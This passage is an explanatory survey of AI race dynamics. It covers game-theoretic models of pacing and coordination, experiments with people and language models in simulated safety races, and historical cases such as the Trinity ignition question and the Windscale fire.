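Most proposals for restraint are less drastic than a permanent stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. The hazard is positive when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can handle, and zero otherwise. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

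Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of matching safety's speed, each moves 0.5 faster, and its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a firm slows to safety's speed while its rival keeps racing, its profits grow more slowly by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The values 0.5 and 1 are the thresholds that separate the possible outcomes.

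If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, both firms earn more in a joint race than by pacing. An agreement to pace cannot last, because either firm can break away and do at least as well as it would in a joint race.

If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm whose rival is determined to race does better by racing too. Either pacing or racing can therefore persist, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

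Above 1, a universal race is no longer stable. A leader at the edge of what is safe gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The firms can still keep to the pace of safety research.

Pacing is easier when safety research advances faster, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed and the hazard were constant above the safe level, the dividing lines would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is also easier when firms care more about future profits.

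However, pacing has to begin in time. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a leader slightly above the safe level may pause while its rival and safety research catch up. A leader too far above that level races on, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger for too long. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and would have more reason to hold back if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

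#### Why hidden internal models are a problem

AI companies often use models internally that their rivals know little about. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a system, which happens after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unseen for the length of the delay. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now moving at full speed.

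Pacing fails at a low hazard however short the delay is, and can survive any delay at a high hazard. In between, there is a maximum delay beyond which a company gains by cheating. In the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, the maximum delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a secret race at the higher hazard puts more of the cheater's own profits at risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could help by revealing progress before deployment.

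The firms in the model have fixed incentives and cannot choose how carefully they test. The model therefore shows when competitors could agree to slow down, but not whether they would skip particular safety checks without such an agreement.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan also uses his model of three competing companies to estimate the difference between racing and coordination. The race starts when AI automates AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research throughout, so the companies cannot punish or reward each other during the race. He compares the shares they choose with a common rule that sets the same share for all three and maximises their combined payoff.

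In Gan's model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. Capability research then gets less than a thousandth of the companies' computing power, so the rule is close to a halt. Progress continues mainly because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months.

Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepted it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the hazard by 0.25 percentage points to compensate the companies for getting their payoff later. A company acting alone requires 0.75 points, because it bears only a third of the harm its haste causes; a catastrophe would also ruin its two rivals. It requires another 7.5 points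 because the delay would reduce its chance of winning the prize. A racing company therefore refuses any delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month.

To see how much each motive matters, Gan removes them one at a time:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
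| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the harm from its own haste | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize as the first step accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the companies instead start by counting all the harm they cause, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm will take more risk for the same prize.

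#### Why restraint by one company achieves little

If one company adopts the share set by the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Either rival can still win the prize or cause a catastrophe. A voluntary promise by all three would have a similar weakness, since each would gain by breaking it.

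Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. Because the accord does not limit speed, it leaves the companies' reasons to race unchanged. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. But with a 25% safety share, the chance of catastrophe is 54% when companies race and would be 4.1% under a common rule. The model does not assess how well the accord's audits would work in practice.

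#### The inputs are assumptions

Gan did not estimate these probabilities from data. He took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and set the reward for speed to match an assumed 50% share for capability research. The model can therefore show only what would have to motivate companies to race this hard, and cannot confirm that they do.

The prize also matters less when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. The calibration fails below about 12%, because the companies' impatience and disregard for harm to their rivals would then push them beyond the assumed 50% even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, which should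 be more dangerous.

The calibration also fails if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, because no reward for speed then makes 50% a stable choice. If Gan keeps the original reward instead, companies facing a 9- or 12-month period race at the model's maximum of 95%, so the failure does not mean that the prize stops mattering.

A more basic assumption is that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not improve during a delay, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so the companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. The common rule also protects only the companies' payoffs, so a government that cared about everyone else's losses might choose a different speed.

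### Does transparency help?

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams often take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that visibility usually helps rivals stop. Both results can be right, because players in the two models have different information and can do different things with it.

In the one-shot model, a team that discovers a close rival cuts corners, and neither team can respond to the other's choice. In the models of races over time, firms see whether a rival is still advancing. A firm that stops can expect the other to stop too, and one that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know where both of them started, so they never discover that a rival they thought was distant is level with them.

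Each model leaves out the other's main effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot reward a rival's restraint, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms cannot secretly weaken their precautions to win a close contest. For AI companies, this suggests evidence of whether a rival has paused a training run would be safer to share than a detailed ranking of everyone's capabilities. But the two are hard to separate, because an evaluator who shows that a company has paused may also reveal how far it has got.

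Sharing the technology itself could slow a race in some cases and make it riskier in others. In Gan's model, if companies immediately published all their capability findings, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would be slower and incomplete, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can make a laggard that had no chance of winning capable enough to gamble, though it may calm a rival that catches up completely.

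The value of monitoring can also change during a race. In Tan's model, verification slows development but makes the final stage, when one side may try to break away, less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a related problem with a pause between two countries. Computing power keeps growing while the agreement holds, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier. Monitoring that gives the other country enough time to respond at the start of a pause may be too slow a few years later.

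## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

Players in formal models know every payoff and never miscalculate. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how people and language models behave when they face similar choices. Both adapt a game from *To regulate or not* (2019) by Han, Pereira and colleagues.

### When safe play is better but loses out

In the game, two developers race over many rounds and choose safe or unsafe development in each. Safe development costs more, and unsafe development is *s* times as fast. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of losing all its earnings to a setback, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more.

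Suppose the prize is much larger than the income from each round and *s* is 1.5. Earnings are measured per unit of time, and the prize is worth 1 to a safe player who wins alone. Two safe players share it and earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe players finish in two thirds of the time, so each earns 0.75(1 − *p*) on average. Two safe players are therefore better off than two unsafe players if *p* is above 33%.

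However, an unsafe player with a safe rival earns 1.5(1 − *p*), and the rival gets nothing. Safe play tends to spread only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, so 0.5 + 0 must exceed (1 − *p*)(1.5 + 0.75). This requires *p* to be above about 78%. For a speed of *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, players earn more if everyone plays safe, but unsafe play takes over. At a risk of 60%, two safe players earn 0.5 each and two unsafe players 0.3 each, but a player who switches to unsafe play against a safe rival earns 0.6. Below 33%, players earn more if everyone plays unsafe. Han and colleagues judge what is best for society by the players' earnings alone. If a setback also harmed the public, safe play would be best for society at lower risks too.

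With more than two players, the range in which unsafe play wrongly takes over gets wider, because a single unsafe player can beat all the safe ones. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find much less unsafe play if a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. If the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more than the prize, safe play usually spreads, even at some low risks where faster development would leave the players better off.

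Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize. Once the prize is much larger than other income, doubling it doubles every payoff and leaves the comparison unchanged. Enmity is already at its maximum of 1, because a loser and a winner who suffers a setback both get nothing.

### People racing for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". They paired participants at random, and their main analysis covers 338 people.

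A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move took them forward one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who always chose unsafe ran a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. As in the original game, fewer unsafe moves meant proportionally less risk, and a setback took everything the player had earned in the race. But it could only happen to a player who won or tied. A loser kept the income from each round. The paper's formulas give these average earnings:

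| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player could also mix the two moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the prize with a 10% risk of a setback. A player who does this earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

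A player whose rival always plays unsafe can either match the rival or deliberately lose. A player who makes one safe move and otherwise plays unsafe finishes half a step behind, runs no risk and earns 16.6 units. Matching the rival throughout earns 68 units if there is no setback. The two options have equal average earnings when the risk of a setback is (68 − 16.6)/68, or about 76%. A player trying to maximise average earnings would therefore match the rival when the maximum risk is 60% and make the one safe move when it is 90%.

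Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people chose unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict people's choices. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but this choice did not predict unsafe play.

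The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But the groups took part at different times and had different mixes of people. In the 10% group, 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

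### Responding to a rival's last move

After the main hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people made unsafe moves more often after their rival had made one. In the two most detailed versions of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9.

Odds are the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one. The regression estimates the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. The two estimates, 0.607 and 0.640, correspond to factors of about 1.8 (e^0.607) and 1.9 (e^0.640). If a player would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move by the rival, the odds are 1. Multiplying them by 1.9 gives a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%, after an unsafe one. The probability therefore rises by only about a third when the odds nearly double.

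This estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves in a roughly level race. Simpler analyses, which average over the players' own last moves, give a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. The preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair to have its own tendency towards unsafe play, gives a factor of only about 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. This lower figure may be an underestimate, because the researchers paired people at random, so any tendency a pair shared could come from the players influencing each other earlier in the race.

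The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each additional step behind. This association was significant only in the version of the analysis that also accounted for the player's first move. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to take slightly more risk. One possible reason is that habitual risk-takers get ahead because unsafe moves are faster. The experiment gives only limited support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard with a real chance of catching up would be the most likely to gamble.

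Even the link between a rival's unsafe play and a player's own is an association, since the researchers did not control when rivals played unsafe. People may have been afraid of losing, or they may have copied their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han note that copying is common in repeated games that have nothing to do with technology.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most were small, cheap models, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the seven also included Claude Opus 5. Each model played against a copy of itself at all three levels of risk.

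In the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with people at 56%. The models also responded differently to risk. Here are the shares of unsafe moves for the five OpenAI and Google models, next to people's choices after the first round and the predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players reliably copy those who earn more:

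| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it rarely did so at 60% either. If both players always make the same choice, this pattern earns them the most at every level of risk.

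GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average rate of unsafe play, at 54%, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people on this measure, at 51%, but played unsafe only 22% of the time. People also varied more. They showed all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers found, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

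When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This may reflect how well the models follow instructions more than any attitude to risk of their own.

The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly in 97% of its answers, but worked out how a move changed the race in only 22% and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17%. It is unclear how many of the seven models had the same problem.

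In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models showed no steady increase in unsafe play as the number of players grew. This is weak evidence against Han and colleagues' prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

### How much applies to AI developers

The finding most likely to carry over to real AI races is that people respond to what they see a rival do. If AI developers do the same, one developer's visible shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts too, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed. But the participants saw every move and knew their exact risk, whereas AI developers often don't know what safety work a rival has skipped, and they disagree about how dangerous their own systems are.

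The experiment also put only the winner at risk. A setback cost the winner a few pounds, so losing on purpose could be the best choice. In a real AI race, coming second would not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) by Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested language models in a game where six players together had to pay a target amount into a common pool or risk losing all their remaining money. Human groups in earlier studies mostly reached the target when the risk was high. Four of the five language models paid roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero, and four also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice would earn more but hardly changed what they paid. A language model's restraint in a simulated race is therefore poor evidence that it has weighed the danger.

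People who run AI companies have different experience from online participants and far more at stake. Role-playing exercises come closer to the decisions these people make. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act out possible futures of AI. According to Axios, its simulations support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But players who know the game is about an AI race may act out the race they expect.

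Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so people might have chosen them often even when playing alone. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the unsafe play was a response to competition.

### Testing the prize itself

The prize in these races was always 100 units, so neither experiment shows whether a bigger prize makes players accept more risk. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, came closer to testing this in an older experiment on workplace competition. They put 336 students into groups of four. In most versions, one player set the pay and the other three could compete for the highest output by working harder or by sabotaging each other.

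With total pay held constant, a wider gap between the winner's and the losers' pay led to more sabotage. On a scale from 0 to 50, sabotage was about 4 points higher than under equal pay with the smallest gap and 8 points higher with the largest. The increase was about half what theory predicted. Raising total pay without widening the gap had no significant effect, which fits the idea that what matters is how much better winning is than losing. However, sabotage hurts rivals and does not endanger the saboteur, and the pay-setters chose the gaps themselves, so groups with wide gaps may have differed in other ways.

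To test how the prize affects unsafe play, researchers could randomly assign pairs to prizes of 20, 100 or 500 units and keep everything else the same, including the maximum risk. Under Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, matching a rival who always plays unsafe earns more than dropping back once the prize exceeds 47 units at a maximum risk of 60%, or 296 units at 90%. At 90%, raising the prize from 100 to 500 units (£2 to £10) should therefore lead to more unsafe play. If people mainly copy their rival's last move, the larger prize would make little difference.

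Another group could receive a larger payment whether they won or lost, to check that players respond to the gap between the payments for winning and losing and not just to the amount of money. The researchers could also repeat the test with a setback that wipes out both players' earnings, as a catastrophe does for all the companies in Gan's model. Players could then no longer protect themselves by losing.

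## The atomic bomb, Windscale and the R-16 missile: risks taken to be first

Participants in the experiments could lose only a few pounds. Much more was at stake in three weapons programmes of the mid-twentieth century: the American atomic bomb, the British plutonium reactors at Windscale and the Soviet R-16 missile. In each, people knew something about a danger and went ahead while a rival was leading or seemed close. It is less clear whether they did so because of the rival, and for the atomic bomb the dates suggest they did not.

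### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led a small group of physicists who met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One member, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

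Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was in the group and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that two nitrogen nuclei were extremely unlikely to get close enough to react. By his account, the calculation soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he returned, but Compton never saw it.

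Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in detail at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the version now public, report LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so the wartime argument may have differed in places.

LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it, because the reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster. Where the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose one that made the reaction seem more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide with enough energy. They also first counted only the radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they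 considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, so the danger was smaller than that margin suggests. The hot region had to be a sphere with a radius of 57 metres, or the particles from each fusion would escape before passing on their energy. By the report's figures, heating this sphere would take all the energy from splitting more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. At most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, split roughly one kilogram, so it was too weak by a factor of about a hundred million.

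Even so, the three physicists ended by allowing for a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Later work confirmed their conclusion. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) described new calculations by the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. The calculations assumed a 375-megaton explosion and reaction rates far above the measured ones. Even so, the reactions in the air died out almost immediately, after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Batzel concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. In hindsight, Trinity did not endanger the atmosphere, but the people who went ahead with it had to rely on what was known in 1945.

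### What the scientists believed before the test

Accounts conflict on how worried the physicists were that the bomb would set the air on fire. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and those working with him stayed worried until after the test, and Stafford and colleagues say much the same of the physicists in general. Bethe told Horgan that the answer was "absolutely clear" beforehand. On the day, he worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail. He remembered Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether the air would catch fire, as a joke to relieve the tension.

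Two documents suggest that some doubt remained. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and the comparison made it look safer, so he may have exaggerated the earlier doubt. Most likely, the specialists considered the matter settled but a few people around them were not quite sure.

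#### Compton's three in a million

The number most often quoted for this episode comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

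It is unclear what calculation this could have been. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and no results that could be used to derive one. Bethe rejected the figure at least twice. Replying to a magazine article that repeated it, he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply impossible. In 2000, in an answer a colleague passed on to Kent, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". These explanations don't fit together well, since the first blames Buck and the second blames Compton.

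Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected the story, and he would have wanted to correct a false one in which he gambled with the future of humanity. But Compton died in March 1962, about three years after the interview appeared, so his silence is only modest evidence. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan's article gives one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

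There is better evidence for Compton's general attitude. Buck quotes him saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's own recollection, which uses almost the same words.

If Buck's figure is right, Compton was extremely cautious by the standards of the race models. Under the break-even rule, a limit of three in a million implies that, compared with beating Germany, losing to it was only three millionths as bad as destroying the world. A player with an enmity of 0.4 would accept a risk more than 100,000 times as large.

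Compton's limit was lax by other standards. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent, writing about particle colliders, argues that to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if the lives of future generations counted for nothing. Compton's limit for a single test was about three billion times as high.

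#### The chance that the calculation was wrong

A calculated risk leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if there was. The possibility of a flaw would alone create a risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

Ord's example of such a mistake is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected it to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. The comparison with the wartime calculation is a little unfair, since a threefold error would not have closed a gap of a hundred million. But Ord notes that the scientists had worked longer on the Castle Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then.

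Wartime secrecy also prevented outside review of the ignition argument. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to argue for stopping and another to analyse the danger independently. This would have taken a few physicists a few weeks or months, and the project lasted three more years, so haste alone can hardly explain why nobody arranged it.

Outsiders could comment only after the war. Before the underwater bomb test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He worried less about the end of the world than about a public backlash against scientists who seemed careless. Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" in an article that March on whether a bomb could explode the air or the sea.

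A later episode suggests that scientists can be casual about such risks even without a wartime enemy. Before the Brookhaven laboratory started a new particle collider in 2000, physicists reviewed whether it could destroy the Earth. Kent reports that one group first described upper bounds on the risk as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew this description after Kent criticised it, and said they relied on theoretical arguments that ruled the danger out. If peacetime reviewers could make this mistake, a weakness in the wartime review need not have come from the race.

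### Was Germany the reason?

Fear of Germany explains why the bomb project started. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter helped win President Roosevelt's support for it. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) reports that leading scientists warned Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

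This fear led to at least one dangerous side project. Ord writes that after the first American reactor started working in late 1942, some scientists feared that Germany had been running one for years and might have enough radioactive material to poison the Allies' food. By mid-1943, they were working out which materials would make the best poison for the Americans to use. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

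Germany decided at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, but they made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did say. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American unit that searched newly captured territory for signs of German nuclear research, found documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the main project continued, and the Trinity test took place on 16 July.

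If the race with Germany had been the main reason to continue, the project should have slowed down over those eight months and some of its scientists should have left. Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had long since given up, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). But he was an exception. The CERN Courier describes a laboratory still working urgently, where few people asked whether they should go on, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

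By then, the project had other reasons to hurry. The war with Japan continued, the government had spent nearly $2 billion, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Ord notes that the planners had always wanted a bomb before the Germans had one and before the war ended by other means.

The race may still have mattered earlier. Bethe and Konopinski began their work on ignition when Germany looked like a serious rival, and the pressure could have made them less thorough. But they got the right answer, and Compton says he would have stopped if it had been different.

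Stopping might not have removed the danger, either. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere. American restraint would have protected the world only if the Germans had understood the danger too. They may have had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that the idea plainly did not please Hitler. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, but Inside Science attributes this largely to logistical problems.

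Trinity did cause harm nearby, spreading radioactive fallout over ranches and villages in New Mexico whose residents had received no warning. The project's doctors had foreseen the problem, but its head, General Leslie Groves, wanted a result in time for the Potsdam conference, and the test went ahead after a night of thunderstorms. The deadline had more to do with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union than with the race against Germany.

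### Windscale: hurrying to impress an ally

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but in 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with other countries. Britain then built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Two years later, the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Ministers hoped that it would keep Britain among the great powers and persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. They also feared that an international ban on testing would take effect before Britain had finished.

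The United States and the Soviet Union were both years ahead of Britain, which was trying to earn a place beside one of them. Nobody in London expected a decisive strategic advantage, but the drive for the bomb still changed what the reactors had to do.

The bomb's designers wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To make it, staff at Windscale loaded the reactors with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that catches fire easily. A later type of cartridge held more of this alloy and had less aluminium around it. Lithium absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor running, so the operators had to compensate with slightly enriched uranium. Fans cooled the reactors by blowing air through the core and up a chimney, so a fire inside would have a steady supply of oxygen and a route to the open air.

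The graphite in the core was a separate hazard, because neutrons push its carbon atoms out of place, which stores energy that can escape suddenly as heat. The operators discovered this in 1952, when a reactor heated up unexpectedly while it was shut down. After that, they began releasing the energy from time to time by warming the core, a procedure called annealing. Annealing became less reliable over the years, as some of the graphite did not release its energy. Managers nevertheless lengthened the interval between anneals, and the thermometers were positioned for normal running, so they could miss the hottest spots during an anneal.

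On 7 October 1957, operators began annealing one of the reactors. The next day, they heated the core again because they thought the release of energy was fading too early. By 10 October, uranium was burning in about 150 fuel channels. Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. On 11 October, staff pumped in water, which could have caused an explosion, and shut off the air, and the fire went out. Radioactive iodine had spread over the countryside, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres. Nobody died in the fire itself, but a later estimate was that it caused around 240 cancers, spread over decades and impossible to tell apart from other cases.

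#### What the inquiry found

Sir William Penney's inquiry reported less than three weeks after the fire. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. It also criticised their instruments, their instructions and how the organisation divided responsibility. The inquiry thought the fire had probably started in a damaged uranium cartridge, but that a lithium cartridge was also possible.

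Penney ran Britain's bomb laboratory, which received the tritium, so he was not well placed to ask whether the bomb programme had demanded too much of the reactors. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had just won President Eisenhower's support for renewed cooperation and feared that the full report would put Congress off, so he published only a summary. The full report stayed secret until 1988.

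The race for a hydrogen bomb explains why the reactor contained tritium cartridges and why shutting it down would have been so unwelcome, but it explains the fire less well. The graphite would have stored energy even if the reactor had made only plutonium, and the cooling system dated from the 1940s, when Britain was hurrying to build its first atomic bomb. The second heating was a mistake by people who thought it was safe. The surviving evidence doesn't settle whether the reactor would have burned under a slower programme, so it can't show that the race caused the fire.

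The politicians who had pushed for speed got what they wanted. Britain successfully tested a megaton-range bomb on 8 November 1957, less than a month after the fire, and the United States restored cooperation in 1958. Ministers would have had little reason to conclude that they should have gone more slowly.

#### The filters on the chimneys

Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's nuclear research laboratory, insisted on filters for the Windscale chimneys after hearing that radioactive particles had turned up around an American reactor. Construction had already begun, so the engineers had to put the filters at the top, more than 100 metres above the ground. Many of them thought this was a waste of money and effort, and the filters became known as Cockcroft's Follies.

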